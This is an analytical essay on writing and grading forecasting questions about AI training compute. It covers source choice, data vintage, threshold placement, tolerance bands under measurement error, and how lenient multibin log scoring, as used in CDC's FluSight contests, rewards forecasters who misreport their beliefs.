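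A stricter definition removes ambiguity but can leave the grader without a usable source. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 questions that their AI system had written. The expert would have annulled three, all because data were missing. In two of those, the permitted sources didn't publish what the question required. For compute, the safest approach is usually to adopt the main source's definition and state how to adjust a developer's figure that includes anything outside that definition.

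Even the split by country can leave models out. RAND tells forecasters to find US models by filtering Epoch AI's data for entries whose country "is exactly" the United States, and to find the others by excluding every entry that includes the United States. A model built jointly by an American and a French company would pass neither filter.

### Ranking the sources

RAND ranks direct statements by developers first and Epoch AI's estimates second. If there is no developer statement and Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, the organisers will consult experts or other research organisations.

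The argument for putting developers' figures first is that they are more accurate. If a developer's figure is within 30% of the true value nine times in ten, a figure of 8 × 10^26 leaves about an 8% chance that the true value is at least 10^27. An outside estimate of 8 × 10^26 leaves a 37% chance, even if it merits Epoch AI's Confident label.

The argument against relying on developers' statements is that developers choose when to make them. Sam McCandlish's statement about Claude's compute is a rare exception to their secrecy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure brings a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue important enough to justify it. Developers with a reason to correct high estimates may have none to correct low ones. If they correct only the high ones, they remove false Yes answers but leave false No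 answers in place, which biases a batch of questions towards No even if the original errors were symmetric. A developer that wants to look bigger would bias the answers towards Yes.

McCandlish's statement also shows that a disclosure can be hard to use. It came from a co-founder, and RAND doesn't specify whether an executive's post counts as a direct statement by the developer. An upper limit of 10^26 would be enough to rule out 10^27 for a named model, but McCandlish didn't name one. A question writer could accept upper and lower limits as well as exact figures, provided they refer to an identified model.

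Naming an organisation as the second source can still leave the answer unclear. Epoch AI lists a figure below 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but its ranges for the chips and training time imply a figure above 10^26, so the answer to a question about that threshold would depend on which figure was used. RAND reduces this risk by directing forecasters to a particular dataset, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*.

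RAND ignores that dataset's confidence labels. Suppose the dataset records a model at 2 × 10^27. The chance that its true value is below 10^27 is 16% if the error is a factor of 3 and 37% if it is a factor of 31, but the question resolves Yes in both cases. Requiring a Confident label would avoid some false Yes answers, but it would also exclude many of the most secretive developers, who may well have the largest models. RAND's choice is reasonable for deciding the outcome, and a grader can still use the label when scoring.

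*How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, relies on Epoch AI's method instead of its figures. An ASL-3 model is one that requires the third level of safeguards in Anthropic's safety policy. The market's creator will use the first credible report of the model's compute. If traders disagree about how to estimate compute, the creator will follow the method in Epoch AI's latest report as closely as is practical. This works for models that Epoch AI hasn't covered, but the creator may have to guess at utilization or the token count. Epoch AI could also change its method after people have placed their bets. Disputes about what is credible may go to a one-week poll, whose voters may have bet on the result.

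### Fixing the vintage

Compute estimates change as evidence arrives, so the question writer also needs to specify the vintage, meaning the version of the figure on a given date. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that recent months of his chart of record training runs can change as Epoch AI adds models.

Suppose Epoch AI records a model at 8 × 10^26 FLOP in May 2027 and raises the estimate to 1.1 × 10^27 in August. If a question's threshold lies between those estimates, it resolves No using the first published figure and Yes using the figure on 1 September. If the question uses the latest figure, its answer can change again with any later revision.

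Using the first estimate settles the question quickly and prevents anyone from waiting for a figure they prefer, but the first estimate rests on the least evidence. The benefit of waiting depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold. If better evidence cuts the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.30 orders of magnitude and the estimate stays at 8 × 10^26, the chance of a wrong answer falls only from 44% to 37%. For an estimate of 3.2 × 10^26, it falls from 21% to 5%.

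The best compromise is usually to grade the question from the data as it stands on a fixed date some months after the deadline. The grader should save a copy that day and ignore later changes. This rule would also have prevented any argument over the revised OSWorld score in the AI Digest survey.

RAND sets no such date. If a model appears without compute information, the organisers wait for Epoch AI's estimate. If the model qualifies, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and forecasts made after that date don't count. This is a good way to separate the date of the event from the date of the evidence. But the rules don't cover a case where the question resolves Yes because an estimate puts a model above 10^27, and the estimate is later revised to 9 × 10^26.

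RAND does allow for one kind of revision. It will void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10^27 FLOP. This rule is sensible because forecasters were meant to predict the first crossing. When the question opened, Epoch AI put the largest model, Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.30, there was a 16% chance that Grok 4 had already reached 10^27, and with 0.61 the chance was 31%. RAND set no time limit for such evidence, so a disclosure in 2028 could in principle void a question that had resolved Yes in 2026.

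A voided question has no score, so forecasters should report the probability of Yes given that the question isn't voided. Someone who expects a 60% chance of Yes, 30% of No and 10% of a void should report 60/90, or 67%. Voiding also denies credit to forecasters who correctly thought that outside estimates were too low, because it removes a question exactly when analysts had underestimated a large model.

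### Placing the threshold

If the record lies d orders of magnitude from the threshold and its error has standard deviation σ, the chance that the true value is on the other side is

1 − Φ(d/σ)

The 37%, 44% and 46% in the running example come from this calculation, under the same assumptions. Rearranging the formula gives the distance needed to keep wrong answers rare.

| Error in the record (90% interval) | Distance for a 10% chance of a wrong answer | For 5% | For 1% |
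|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of about 3 | Factor of 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 6 | 10 | 26 |
| Factor of about 31 | Factor of 15 | 32 | 130 |

The 5% column repeats the error factors because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. Five percent is also a reasonable target. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their automated system resolves about 5% of questions wrongly for ordinary reasons, such as misreading a source, so reducing measurement mistakes below that rate would help little if the rest of the process were no better.

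Other evidence can change these chances considerably. The forecaster in the running example starts with a distribution for the true value that has mean 27.1 and standard deviation 0.2 on the log10 scale. After seeing a record of 8 × 10^26 with an error of 0.30, the forecaster should move to a mean of 27.04 and a standard deviation of 0.17. That leaves a 59% chance that the true value is at least 10^27, so the forecaster should think a No resolution is more likely wrong than right. The true value is less likely to exceed the record when the record is the largest of many estimates, because the largest tends to be too high.

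The table also assumes that the record is known, but the question writer must choose a threshold before it exists. If the threshold is at the median of what forecasters expect, and their uncertainty about the true value has standard deviation τ, the chance of a wrong resolution is

arctan(σ/τ)/π

with the angle in radians. For an error of 0.30 and the forecaster's uncertainty of 0.2, this is 31%. If the question were about a more distant year and the uncertainty were 1.0, it would be 9%. A given measurement error therefore does less harm when the future is more uncertain.

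Moving the threshold away from the median reduces the risk of a wrong resolution, but it also makes the question less useful. In the running example, a threshold of 5 × 10^27, four times the median, lowers that risk to about 5%. But the true value has only a 0.1% chance of being that high, so almost every Yes would result from measurement error. With an uncertainty of 1.0, a threshold 14 times the median gives the same 5% risk, and the true value still has a 13% chance of exceeding it. That question is still worth asking, although a Yes would be far less trustworthy than a No.

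When RAND's question opened, its threshold seemed low enough that measurement error was unlikely to change the answer. If compute for the largest run had kept growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, it would have reached about 7.7 × 10^27 by the deadline, and a record with an error of a factor of 10 would have had only a 7% chance of falling on the wrong side of the threshold. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the consensus in mid-December 2025 as 81% for a US developer and 55% for a non-US one.

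The recorded values then stopped following the trend. In September 2026, when the trend implied a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known run, so its estimates gave no grounds for a Yes. Either developers had not trained much larger models, or they had disclosed too little for Epoch AI to say so. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thought Anthropic's Mythos was plausibly one of the first two models large enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. The New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is also close, but under RAND's rules a newspaper's figure counts only if it amounts to a statement by the developer or Epoch AI adopts it. The threshold was expected to be well below the largest run but may end up close to it.

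Using many thresholds spreads the risk of a wrong resolution across them but doesn't remove it. Manifold's market on the first ASL-3 model offers answers about half an order of magnitude apart. If the true value is equally likely to be anywhere within one of these ranges, an estimate with an error of 0.30 falls in the right range only 54% of the time, and one with an error of 0.61 only 31%. If a question asks for the number itself and is scored with the CRPS, a small change in the estimate changes the score only slightly.

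### When no figure appears

Epoch AI has declined to estimate compute for some important models, including o1 and o3. RAND turns to experts only if Epoch AI has stopped providing estimates. If Epoch AI is still publishing estimates but has none for the model in question, the organisers wait, and the rules set no time limit. Manifold's creator decided in November 2025 to count Claude Opus 4.5 as the first ASL-3 model and is also waiting for a credible compute figure. McCandlish's statement doesn't provide one because it covers models released in 2026.

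The question could instead resolve No if no figure is published within a set period. This rule is simple and prompt, but figures don't go missing at random. If the developers with the largest models are also the most secretive, a missing figure is more likely to correspond to a Yes than a published one is to be wrong. Sometimes a very rough estimate is enough to resolve the question. If an undisclosed run looks a thousand times larger than a known run of 10^26 FLOP, a 31-fold error would still leave it above 10^27. The rules should let a panel decide such cases and annul the question only when the panel can't settle it.

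Annulment avoids penalising forecasters for a failure of measurement, but it also discards what they got right. Bosse and colleagues found that the forecasting platform Metaculus had annulled about 8% of its questions. One was Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), about whether the government would find before 2026 that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP. Its 32 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled it on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that day. The order had required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, and without it the government had no obvious way to make such a finding. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), a question on whether the order would be revoked or amended, resolved Yes on the same day.

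Metaculus could have left the question open and resolved it No if the government made no finding. A 90% forecast would then have received a Brier score of 0.81, mostly because of an election result. Annulment was fairer to forecasters who had been thinking about compute. But the event they had in mind probably happened within weeks, since the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025. If the question had named Epoch AI as a second source, the same forecast could have scored 0.01. Question writers should name a backup source from the start, because an institution's duty to publish can end.

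Annulling a question whenever the 90% interval around the record includes the threshold would leave reliable questions, but mostly easy ones. For a threshold of 10^27, even an error of a factor of 3 would annul the question for any record between 3.2 × 10^26 and 3.2 × 10^27. The forecaster in the running example would expect that to happen 82% of the time. Some quantities are best left out of questions altogether. A Manifold market on the predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, omitted those about capital spending and power use because its creator thought they might be too hard to assess for private companies.

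### Forecasting the published figure or the truth

Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* is about estimates, so a published estimate is the outcome by definition. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is instead about the compute actually used, which outsiders rarely know.

Metaculus nevertheless resolved two dates of the second question to three significant digits, at 13,500 and 31,700 petaFLOPS-days (1.17 × 10^24 and 2.74 × 10^24 FLOP). The forecasters' median for the first date was 16,980, or 1.26 times the official answer. The error in a typical outside estimate could easily explain that gap, so these figures don't show whether the forecasters aimed too high or too low.

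A grader can check a forecast of a published figure, but forecasters must predict what the people who make the estimates will do as well as what developers will do. Even an engineer who knew the true value in the running example should give only a 60% chance that an outside estimate with an error of 0.30 will reach 10^27. Readers can also misread such a probability. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

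Forecasting the true compute value gives policymakers the probability they want, but the forecast can be scored only if the developer eventually discloses the value, or with a statistical correction for measurement error. If scoring depended on disclosure, developers would also determine which questions were scored by choosing which figures to release. For most purposes, it is better to ask about the published estimate, say so in the title, and state the expected error so that readers can work out what the forecast implies about the true value. Adding a separate question about the true value, scored only if the developer discloses it within five years, would take little extra work.

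Applied to RAND's question, these choices could produce the following wording:

> Will Epoch AI's Large-Scale AI Models dataset, as saved on 30 November 2027, list a model published between the opening of this question and 31 May 2027 with training compute of at least 10^27 FLOP? If a developer has published a figure or limit for a named model, it will replace Epoch AI's estimate after being adjusted to the definition Epoch AI used on the opening date. If a leading model has neither, a panel named in advance will decide by 31 December 2027 whether it more likely than not qualifies. The question is void only if the panel can't decide a case that would affect the answer. Later revisions, including those for earlier models, will not change the result.

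## Choosing how wide the tolerance should be

When a forecast is a single number, graders often mark it as a hit or a miss, depending on whether it falls inside a tolerance band around the recorded value. The grader chooses the band's width, and a poor choice can hide the difference between good and bad forecasters.

### False misses and false hits

Errors in the recorded value can cause two kinds of scoring mistake. A false miss is a forecast that was close enough to the true value but falls outside the tolerance band, and a false hit is one that was too far from the true value but falls inside the band because the error is in the same direction as the forecast's.

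Let h be the half-width of the band in orders of magnitude, σ the standard deviation of the error in the record, and d the distance between the forecast and the true value. The forecast is a hit if the record lands within h of it, which has probability

Φ((h − d)/σ) − Φ((−h − d)/σ)

For a perfect forecast, d is zero and the formula reduces to 2Φ(h/σ) − 1. A factor-2 band has a half-width h of log 2, or 0.301, and Epoch AI's Confident label implies an error σ of 0.304 before rounding. The ratio h/σ is then 0.99, so a perfect forecast has a 68% chance of being a hit. The table gives the chances for both band widths and for the errors implied by the Confident and Likely labels.

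| Band | Error in the record | Forecast exactly right | Forecast wrong by a factor of 3 | Forecast wrong by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.30 | 68% | 28% | 1% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.30 | 88% | 50% | 4% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.61 | 38% | 29% | 11% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.61 | 57% | 44% | 19% |

With the smaller error, widening the band from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3 cuts the miss rate of an exactly correct forecast from 32% to 12%, but it also raises the pass rate of a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 3 from 28% to 50%. With the larger error, neither band separates the two forecasts well. Under the factor-2 band, the correct forecast passes 38% of the time and the wrong one passes 29% of the time.

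### Tolerance intervals and guard bands

Factories have the same problem when they inspect parts with imperfect instruments. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012), published by OIML, the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, separates two ranges that a hit-or-miss rule usually merges. The tolerance interval contains the true values a part is allowed to have, while the acceptance interval contains the measured values an inspector will pass. If the two differ, the gap between their limits is called a guard band.

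The guide calls the chance of passing a bad part the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In forecasting, the property inspected is the forecast's distance from the true value. A false miss harms the forecaster, and a false hit harms anyone who relies on the forecaster's track record.

In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, and about 90 in every 100 are. The error of the inspectors' meter has a standard deviation of 0.04 ohms, so they pass only resistors that measure within 0.18 ohms of the target. Of 100 resistors, they pass 84, including 1 bad one, and reject 16, including 7 good ones.

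A guard band can also favour the producer. If a police radar has a standard deviation of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more.

A grader might want similar certainty before dropping a forecaster from a panel. Suppose the tolerance is a factor of 3 and the error in the record is 0.30. To be 95% sure that a forecast was outside the tolerance, the grader should call it a miss only if it differs from the record by a factor of more than 9.5. That factor is the tolerance of 3 multiplied by 3.2, the edge of the record's 90% interval.

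The grader can't be as sure of a hit as of a miss. Even a forecast identical to the record has only an 88% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, if the record is the only evidence. A grader who applied these requirements would have to call every forecast within a factor of 9.5 of the record undecided.

### The 0.3 rule

Proficiency testing is an even closer parallel. A testing provider sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with an assigned value, which is itself an estimate. According to the current edition of ISO 13528, the international standard for these tests, the procedures can also assess expert opinions if there is an independent reference value to compare them with (ISO, 2022).

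The provider scores each laboratory as

z = (result − assigned value)/σ_pt

where σ_pt is a standard deviation that the provider chooses for scoring. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable. In the previous edition, ISO (2015) lets the provider ignore error in the assigned value if its standard deviation is less than 0.3 σ_pt. Including an error of that size would replace σ_pt with √(1 + 0.3²) σ_pt, or 1.04 σ_pt, so no score would change by more than about 4%. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet that draws on the 2022 edition, gives the same limit.

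If the edge of the band corresponds to a score of 3, the rule requires the error in the record to be less than a tenth of the half-width. For a factor-3 band, that is 0.048 orders of magnitude, or a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.2. Outside estimates of compute are much less precise than this. An error of 0.30 orders of magnitude would be negligible only in a band of about a factor of 1,100. Even a developer's figure would need a factor-5 band if it were within 30%, the margin in the EU's guidelines, nine times in ten.

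ISO gives a provider who fails the test several options. The best is to find a more accurate reference value. Another is to widen the allowance to

√(h² + (2σ)²)

With an error of 0.30, this widens a factor-3 band to a factor of 5.9. A perfect forecast is then a hit 99% of the time, and one that is off by a factor of 10 is a hit 23% of the time, which may be an acceptable trade-off. With an error of 0.61, the band widens to a factor of 20 and a forecast that is off by a factor of 10 is a hit 69% of the time, so the grader would do better to stop marking hits and misses.

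When different measurement methods give different answers, ISO also allows the provider to report a separate value for each. This would suit GPT-4.5, whose compute is estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores and 2.6 × 10^26 from hardware. With a factor-2 band, a forecast of 1.5 × 10^26 misses the first estimate and hits the second. Publishing both results would be more informative than choosing one. If none of its remedies is possible, ISO tells the provider to give no scores at all.

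### Why the share of false verdicts depends on the forecasters

The grader can calculate the hit probabilities in the table above knowing only the size of the error in the record. To work out what share of the misses are false, the grader must also assume how far forecasts tend to be from the true value. Similarly, OIML notes that the number of wrong decisions in a factory depends on how many parts are close to the limits.

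Suppose one group's forecasts scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.50 orders of magnitude, and another group's with 0.25. The tolerance is a factor of 3, and the error in the record is 0.30 orders of magnitude. The expected results for 100 forecasts from each group are as follows.

| Scatter of forecasts | Within a factor of 3 of the true value | Hits | False hits | Misses | False misses |
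|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66 | 59 | 8 | 41 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 94 | 77 | 2 | 23 | 19 |

Most misses in the weaker group are due to bad forecasts, while 19 of the 23 misses in the stronger group are due to errors in the record. A grader who knows only that a forecast missed therefore can't tell how much the miss should count against the forecaster.

If forecast errors are independent of measurement errors, the grader can estimate how widely forecasts scatter around the true values. Forecasts in the weaker group would scatter around the records with a standard deviation of 0.585. Removing the measurement error, which has a standard deviation of 0.304, leaves √(0.585² − 0.304²), or 0.50.

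Independence is a strong assumption here because forecasters who extrapolate from a database's past estimates will repeat any error those estimates share, such as a wrong figure for utilization. If the new record contains the same error, their forecasts will be closer to the record than that of a forecaster who knew the true value. Both the hit probabilities and the estimate of scatter would then be wrong.

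### The best answer under a hit-or-miss rule

A forecaster who wants a hit should choose the answer whose band is most likely to contain the record. Statisticians call the most probable interval of a given width the modal interval, and the best answer is its midpoint. That midpoint can be far from the mean or median of the forecaster's probability distribution.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the leading developer will keep to its current scale, which would put the record near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a 40% chance that a new data centre will be ready, which would put it near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The forecaster's uncertainty around each figure has a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude. With a factor-2 band, the possible answers compare as follows.

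| Answer | FLOP | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the modal interval | 5.0 × 10^26 | 57% |
| Median | 7.0 × 10^26 | 51% |
| Mean on the log scale | 1.3 × 10^27 | 16% |

The forecaster should answer 5.0 × 10^26, which omits the 40% chance of a model ten times as large. If the grader had announced a factor-5 band, the best answer would have been 1.5 × 10^27, because a band around that figure covers most of both possibilities and has a 91% chance of a hit. Yet the forecaster thinks the record is very unlikely to be close to that figure.

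If the forecaster's distribution is symmetric on the log scale and has a single peak, the mean, median and modal midpoint coincide, and the problem disappears. Forecasts that depend on whether one large project will be finished in time seldom have this shape.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that hit-or-miss scoring makes the modal midpoint the best answer. This is the center of the interval, of a given width, that the forecaster thinks is most likely to contain the outcome. They also prove that, for a given width and a broad enough range of possible beliefs, hit-or-miss scoring is essentially the only method that does this. Giving partial credit for near misses therefore changes which answer is best, as well as making the scoring more lenient. For a forecaster who is uncertain between two outcomes, the new best answer could be far from the old one.

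Brehmer and Gneiting describe the modal interval as a measure of location, since the grader fixes its width and the forecaster can't use it to express uncertainty. They prefer forecasts of the whole distribution. A tolerance band isn't a simple solution for those forecasts either, because a score that simply adds up the probability near the outcome is improper (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018, *Properization*).

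### Measurement error or the decision at stake

Some graders choose a width by convention. Researchers who model how drugs move through the body usually accept predictions within a factor of 2 of the observed value, though some use 1.5 or 3, according to *Predicting Food–Drug Interactions between Piperine and CYP3A4 Substrate Drugs Using PBPK Modeling*. A convention makes studies easier to compare, but a factor of 2 may be too strict for one quantity and too generous for another.

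A grader could instead base the width on measurement error. *Application of a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model to predict isoniazid disposition* does this for a tuberculosis drug, setting the limits 4.26 standard errors either side of the observed mean on a log scale. The data were noisier in some genetic groups than in others, so the accepted range for total exposure to the drug was 0.85 to 1.17 times the mean in one group and 0.50 to 1.97 times in another.

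This method protects good predictions from noisy data, but it also makes hits easiest for the quantities that are measured worst. For a single compute estimate with an error of 0.30, it would give a factor-20 band. Even a band that only matched the record's own 90% interval could be too forgiving. For a Speculative record of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, that band would run from 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^28, so a forecaster who expected barely more compute than GPT-4 used would get a hit.

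The other way to choose the tolerance is to ask how wrong a forecast could be before it led someone to a bad decision. Suppose an agency is buying computing equipment to test new models. If it would buy the same equipment for any forecast within a factor of 3 of the true value, the tolerance should be a factor of 3. ISO favours this approach when there is a clear purpose, because a score then means the same thing in every round of testing.

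ISO warns against setting the width from the participants' own results. If they all do badly, the band widens and about the same share of them pass as before. With only 20 participants, the estimated width can also vary by about 30% from round to round by chance alone.

The tolerance for a forecast about AI should depend on the decision the forecast informs, and the measurement error should determine how much weight to give the verdict. If the agency's record has an error of 0.61, even a perfect forecaster would score only 57% with a factor-3 band. The grader can publish that maximum next to the hit rates, or widen the acceptance band while keeping the tolerance at 3. Calling the wider band the tolerance would wrongly suggest that the agency can accept larger errors. OIML likewise treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a mistake.

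### Percentages and factors

A percentage band is lopsided on a log scale. A forecast within 50% of the record can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times it, which is 0.30 orders of magnitude down but only 0.18 up. The difference is small for narrow bands, such as a 30% band, where the limits are 0.15 down and 0.11 up.

The lopsided band rewards forecasters for aiming low. If errors in the record are symmetric on the log scale, a forecaster who knows the true value has the best chance of a hit under the 50% rule by reporting 87% of it. This raises the hit rate by only about one percentage point when the error is 0.30, but the incentive would bias a whole set of forecasts downward.

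A percentage band of 100% or more has no effective lower limit. A grader who translates "within a factor of 3" as "within 200%" will accept any forecast from zero to three times the recorded value. ISO describes a similar problem in a water-testing scheme, where the normal limits would have accepted a reading of zero for a pollutant that was present, so the organisers added a separate lower limit. For compute, stating the band as a factor is simpler.

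A study can use both kinds of band. *Prediction of infliximab and anti-drug antibody concentrations* reports the share of predictions within 20% of the measured value, within 30%, and within a factor of 2. Reporting several widths shows readers how much the result depends on the width, provided the researchers chose all of them beforehand.

### Fixing the width in advance

A grader who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can determine which forecaster scores higher. Suppose one forecaster is wrong by a factor of 2.5 on every question, while another is wrong by a factor of 1.5 on half the questions and 5 on the rest. With a factor-of-2 tolerance, the first forecaster scores 0% and the second 50%. With a factor-of-3 tolerance, the first scores 100% and the second still scores 50%.

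Forecasters also need to know the width before they answer. In the data-centre example, changing the band from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5 moved the best answer from 5.0 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27. A grader who collects answers under one width and marks them under another penalises forecasters for choosing the best answer for the width they were given.

The confidence label of the eventual record may not be known when the question opens. In that case, the grader can publish a formula, such as ISO's widened allowance, and a table of the error that each label implies. The width then depends on the label and not on the grader's preferences, but forecasters have to guess which label the record will receive.

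### Comparing hit rates with a naive forecast

A hit rate of 80% sounds impressive, but an easy question or a wide band can produce it without any skill. The grader needs to know how often a simple extrapolation of the trend would have hit. Suppose that a trend forecast made a year ahead misses the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude. Adding the error in the record gives these hit rates:

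| Band | Error in the record | Trend forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.30 | 59% | 68% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.30 | 81% | 88% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.61 | 36% | 38% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.61 | 54% | 57% |

With an error of 0.30 and a factor-3 band, a forecaster with an 80% hit rate has done no better than the trend. Perfect knowledge would add only seven percentage points, so hit rates can barely distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who extrapolates the trend. If both forecasts covered the same questions and the errors were independent, the perfect forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors after about 100 questions.

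Weather researchers have built the comparison into the score. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, measure yes-or-no forecasts against the best forecast possible from the base rate alone, given the costs of a false alarm and a missed event. They applied this to forecasts of ice on aircraft, checked against pilots' reports. The skill score was 0.342 when they treated the reports as correct and 0.227 when they assumed ice was present in 10% of the cases where pilots reported none.

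A band can also be too generous to a forecast of no change. If compute doubles, a forecaster who predicted that it would stay the same is exactly at the edge of a factor-2 band and gets a hit. Some drug researchers avoid this by narrowing the band when the change is small. In *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic modelling to predict the clinical effect of CYP3A inhibitors/inducers*, the accepted factor for an observed ratio R above 1 is

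(1.25 + 2(R − 1))/R

The tolerance factor is 1.25 when nothing changes and approaches 2 for large changes. For a doubling it is 1.625, so the accepted range is 1.23-fold to 3.25-fold and a forecast of no change misses. The formula would suit questions about yearly growth, but a narrower band also causes more false misses when the record has large errors.

The choice of naive forecast can matter as much as the choice of band. Extending the 5-fold yearly trend from Grok 4 to September 2026 gives a forecast five times the largest run recorded by then, which would have missed a factor-3 band, while a forecast of no change would have matched the record exactly. A grader should therefore fix both baselines when the question opens, using only the data available then, and report forecasters' hit rates against each.

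## Why tolerance inside a probability score rewards misreporting

Forecasters can raise their expected scores by reporting probabilities they don't believe if a grader credits them with all the probability they placed near the recorded value. This rule is the obvious choice for a grader who allows a tolerance band for single-number forecasts and wants to be equally lenient with probability forecasts.

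### A three-bin example

Suppose a question divides training compute into bins half an order of magnitude wide. A forecaster believes the record for the largest model will fall in one of three neighbouring bins, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The grader adds the probability in the bin that contains the record and the bins on either side, then takes the natural logarithm of the total.

| Bin that contains the record | Forecaster's belief | Credit for the honest forecast | Credit for 100% in the middle bin |
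|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 30% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10^27 to 3.2 × 10^27 | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 3.2 × 10^27 to 10^28 | 30% | 0.7 | 1 |

The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.3 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 1 + 0.3 × ln 0.7 = −0.21. Putting 100% in the middle bin scores ln 1 = 0 in all three cases, the best possible score. Anyone who relied on that forecast would think a model above 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP was impossible, even though the forecaster gives it a 30% chance.

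The ordinary log score uses only the probability assigned to the bin that contains the record. The honest forecast has an expected score of −1.09, while a forecaster who puts all the probability in the middle bin has a 60% chance of scoring minus infinity.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, proves that the lenient rule is equivalent to the ordinary log score applied to a different forecast:

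lenient log score = log score of the blurred forecast + ln(2d + 1)

If the tolerance counts d neighbouring bins on each side, the grader blurs a forecast by spreading each bin's probability equally over that bin and those neighbours. Because the ordinary log score is proper, forecasters do best when the blurred forecast matches their beliefs, so they should submit something sharper than they believe. In the example, 100% in the middle bin blurs to a third in each of the three bins, which is close to the forecaster's beliefs of 30%, 40% and 30%. The honest forecast blurs to 10%, 23%, 33%, 23% and 10%, putting a fifth of the probability on bins the forecaster has ruled out. Blurring is legitimate when a forecast is about the true value and the blur represents measurement error, but here the forecaster is predicting the record itself.

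The best dishonest forecast can shift probability away from the most likely outcome instead of just sharpening the honest forecast. In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster thinks an influenza season will peak in week 4 with probability 1/3, and in week 2, 3, 5 or 6 with probability 1/6 each. The best report is 50% for week 3, 50% for week 5 and nothing for week 4, the most likely week. In another, the forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance and the following weeks progressively less. The best report puts about 91% on week 3, which the forecaster thinks has only a 20% chance.

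### The FluSight contests

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a rule of this kind for several years in FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest that began in 2013. Each week, teams forecast the percentage of doctor's visits that would be for influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. They also forecast the start of the season and the timing and height of its peak.

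CDC often revises these percentages as late reports come in. To reduce the effect of revisions on scores, it began counting a set number of neighbouring values as correct in the 2015–16 season, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019). The rule eventually covered five bins (0.5 percentage points) on each side for percentages and one week on each side for dates. CDC's guide for the teams, *Forecast Evaluation*, gives the example of a forecast with 20% on week 44, 30% on week 45 and 10% on week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, whereas the ordinary log score would be ln 0.3 = −1.20.

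The tolerance did not fit the revisions well. Reich, Brooks and colleagues found in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* that CDC eventually changed 10% of its first figures by more than 0.5 points. That share was over 51% in one of its ten regions and under 1% in another, so the same band was too narrow for the first and unnecessary for the second. The one-week allowance for dates could also be too small. In another region, the early data for 2015–16 put the start of the season in week 2 of 2016. One revision moved it to week 51 of 2015, and a later one moved it to week 4 of 2016. Counting weeks 3 to 5 as correct would not have helped a team that trusted either of the earlier dates.

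CDC also scored forecasts against the figures as they stood in week 28 (July), when most revisions were presumably complete. The outcomes were therefore fairly reliable, and the tolerance mainly made up for the preliminary data teams had started from.

The organisers had a second reason for the rule. Reich and colleagues, who included CDC staff, explain that public health officials designed the score to reflect "accuracy of practical significance", and that it is easy to interpret. Reversing the logarithm of a team's average score gives the typical probability that the team assigned to values close enough to count as correct. In the most predictable region, this was 54% for the better models' forecasts one to four weeks ahead, a figure that an official can understand without knowing what a log score is.

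### Bracher's test and the reply

To measure how much a team could gain, Bracher took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for 2016–17 and treated them as the team's honest beliefs. For each forecast, he calculated the report that would maximise the expected score, then compared both versions with what happened.

| Forecast | Average score as submitted | Average score after adjustment | Increase in typical credited probability |
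|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 12% |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 6% |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 7% |
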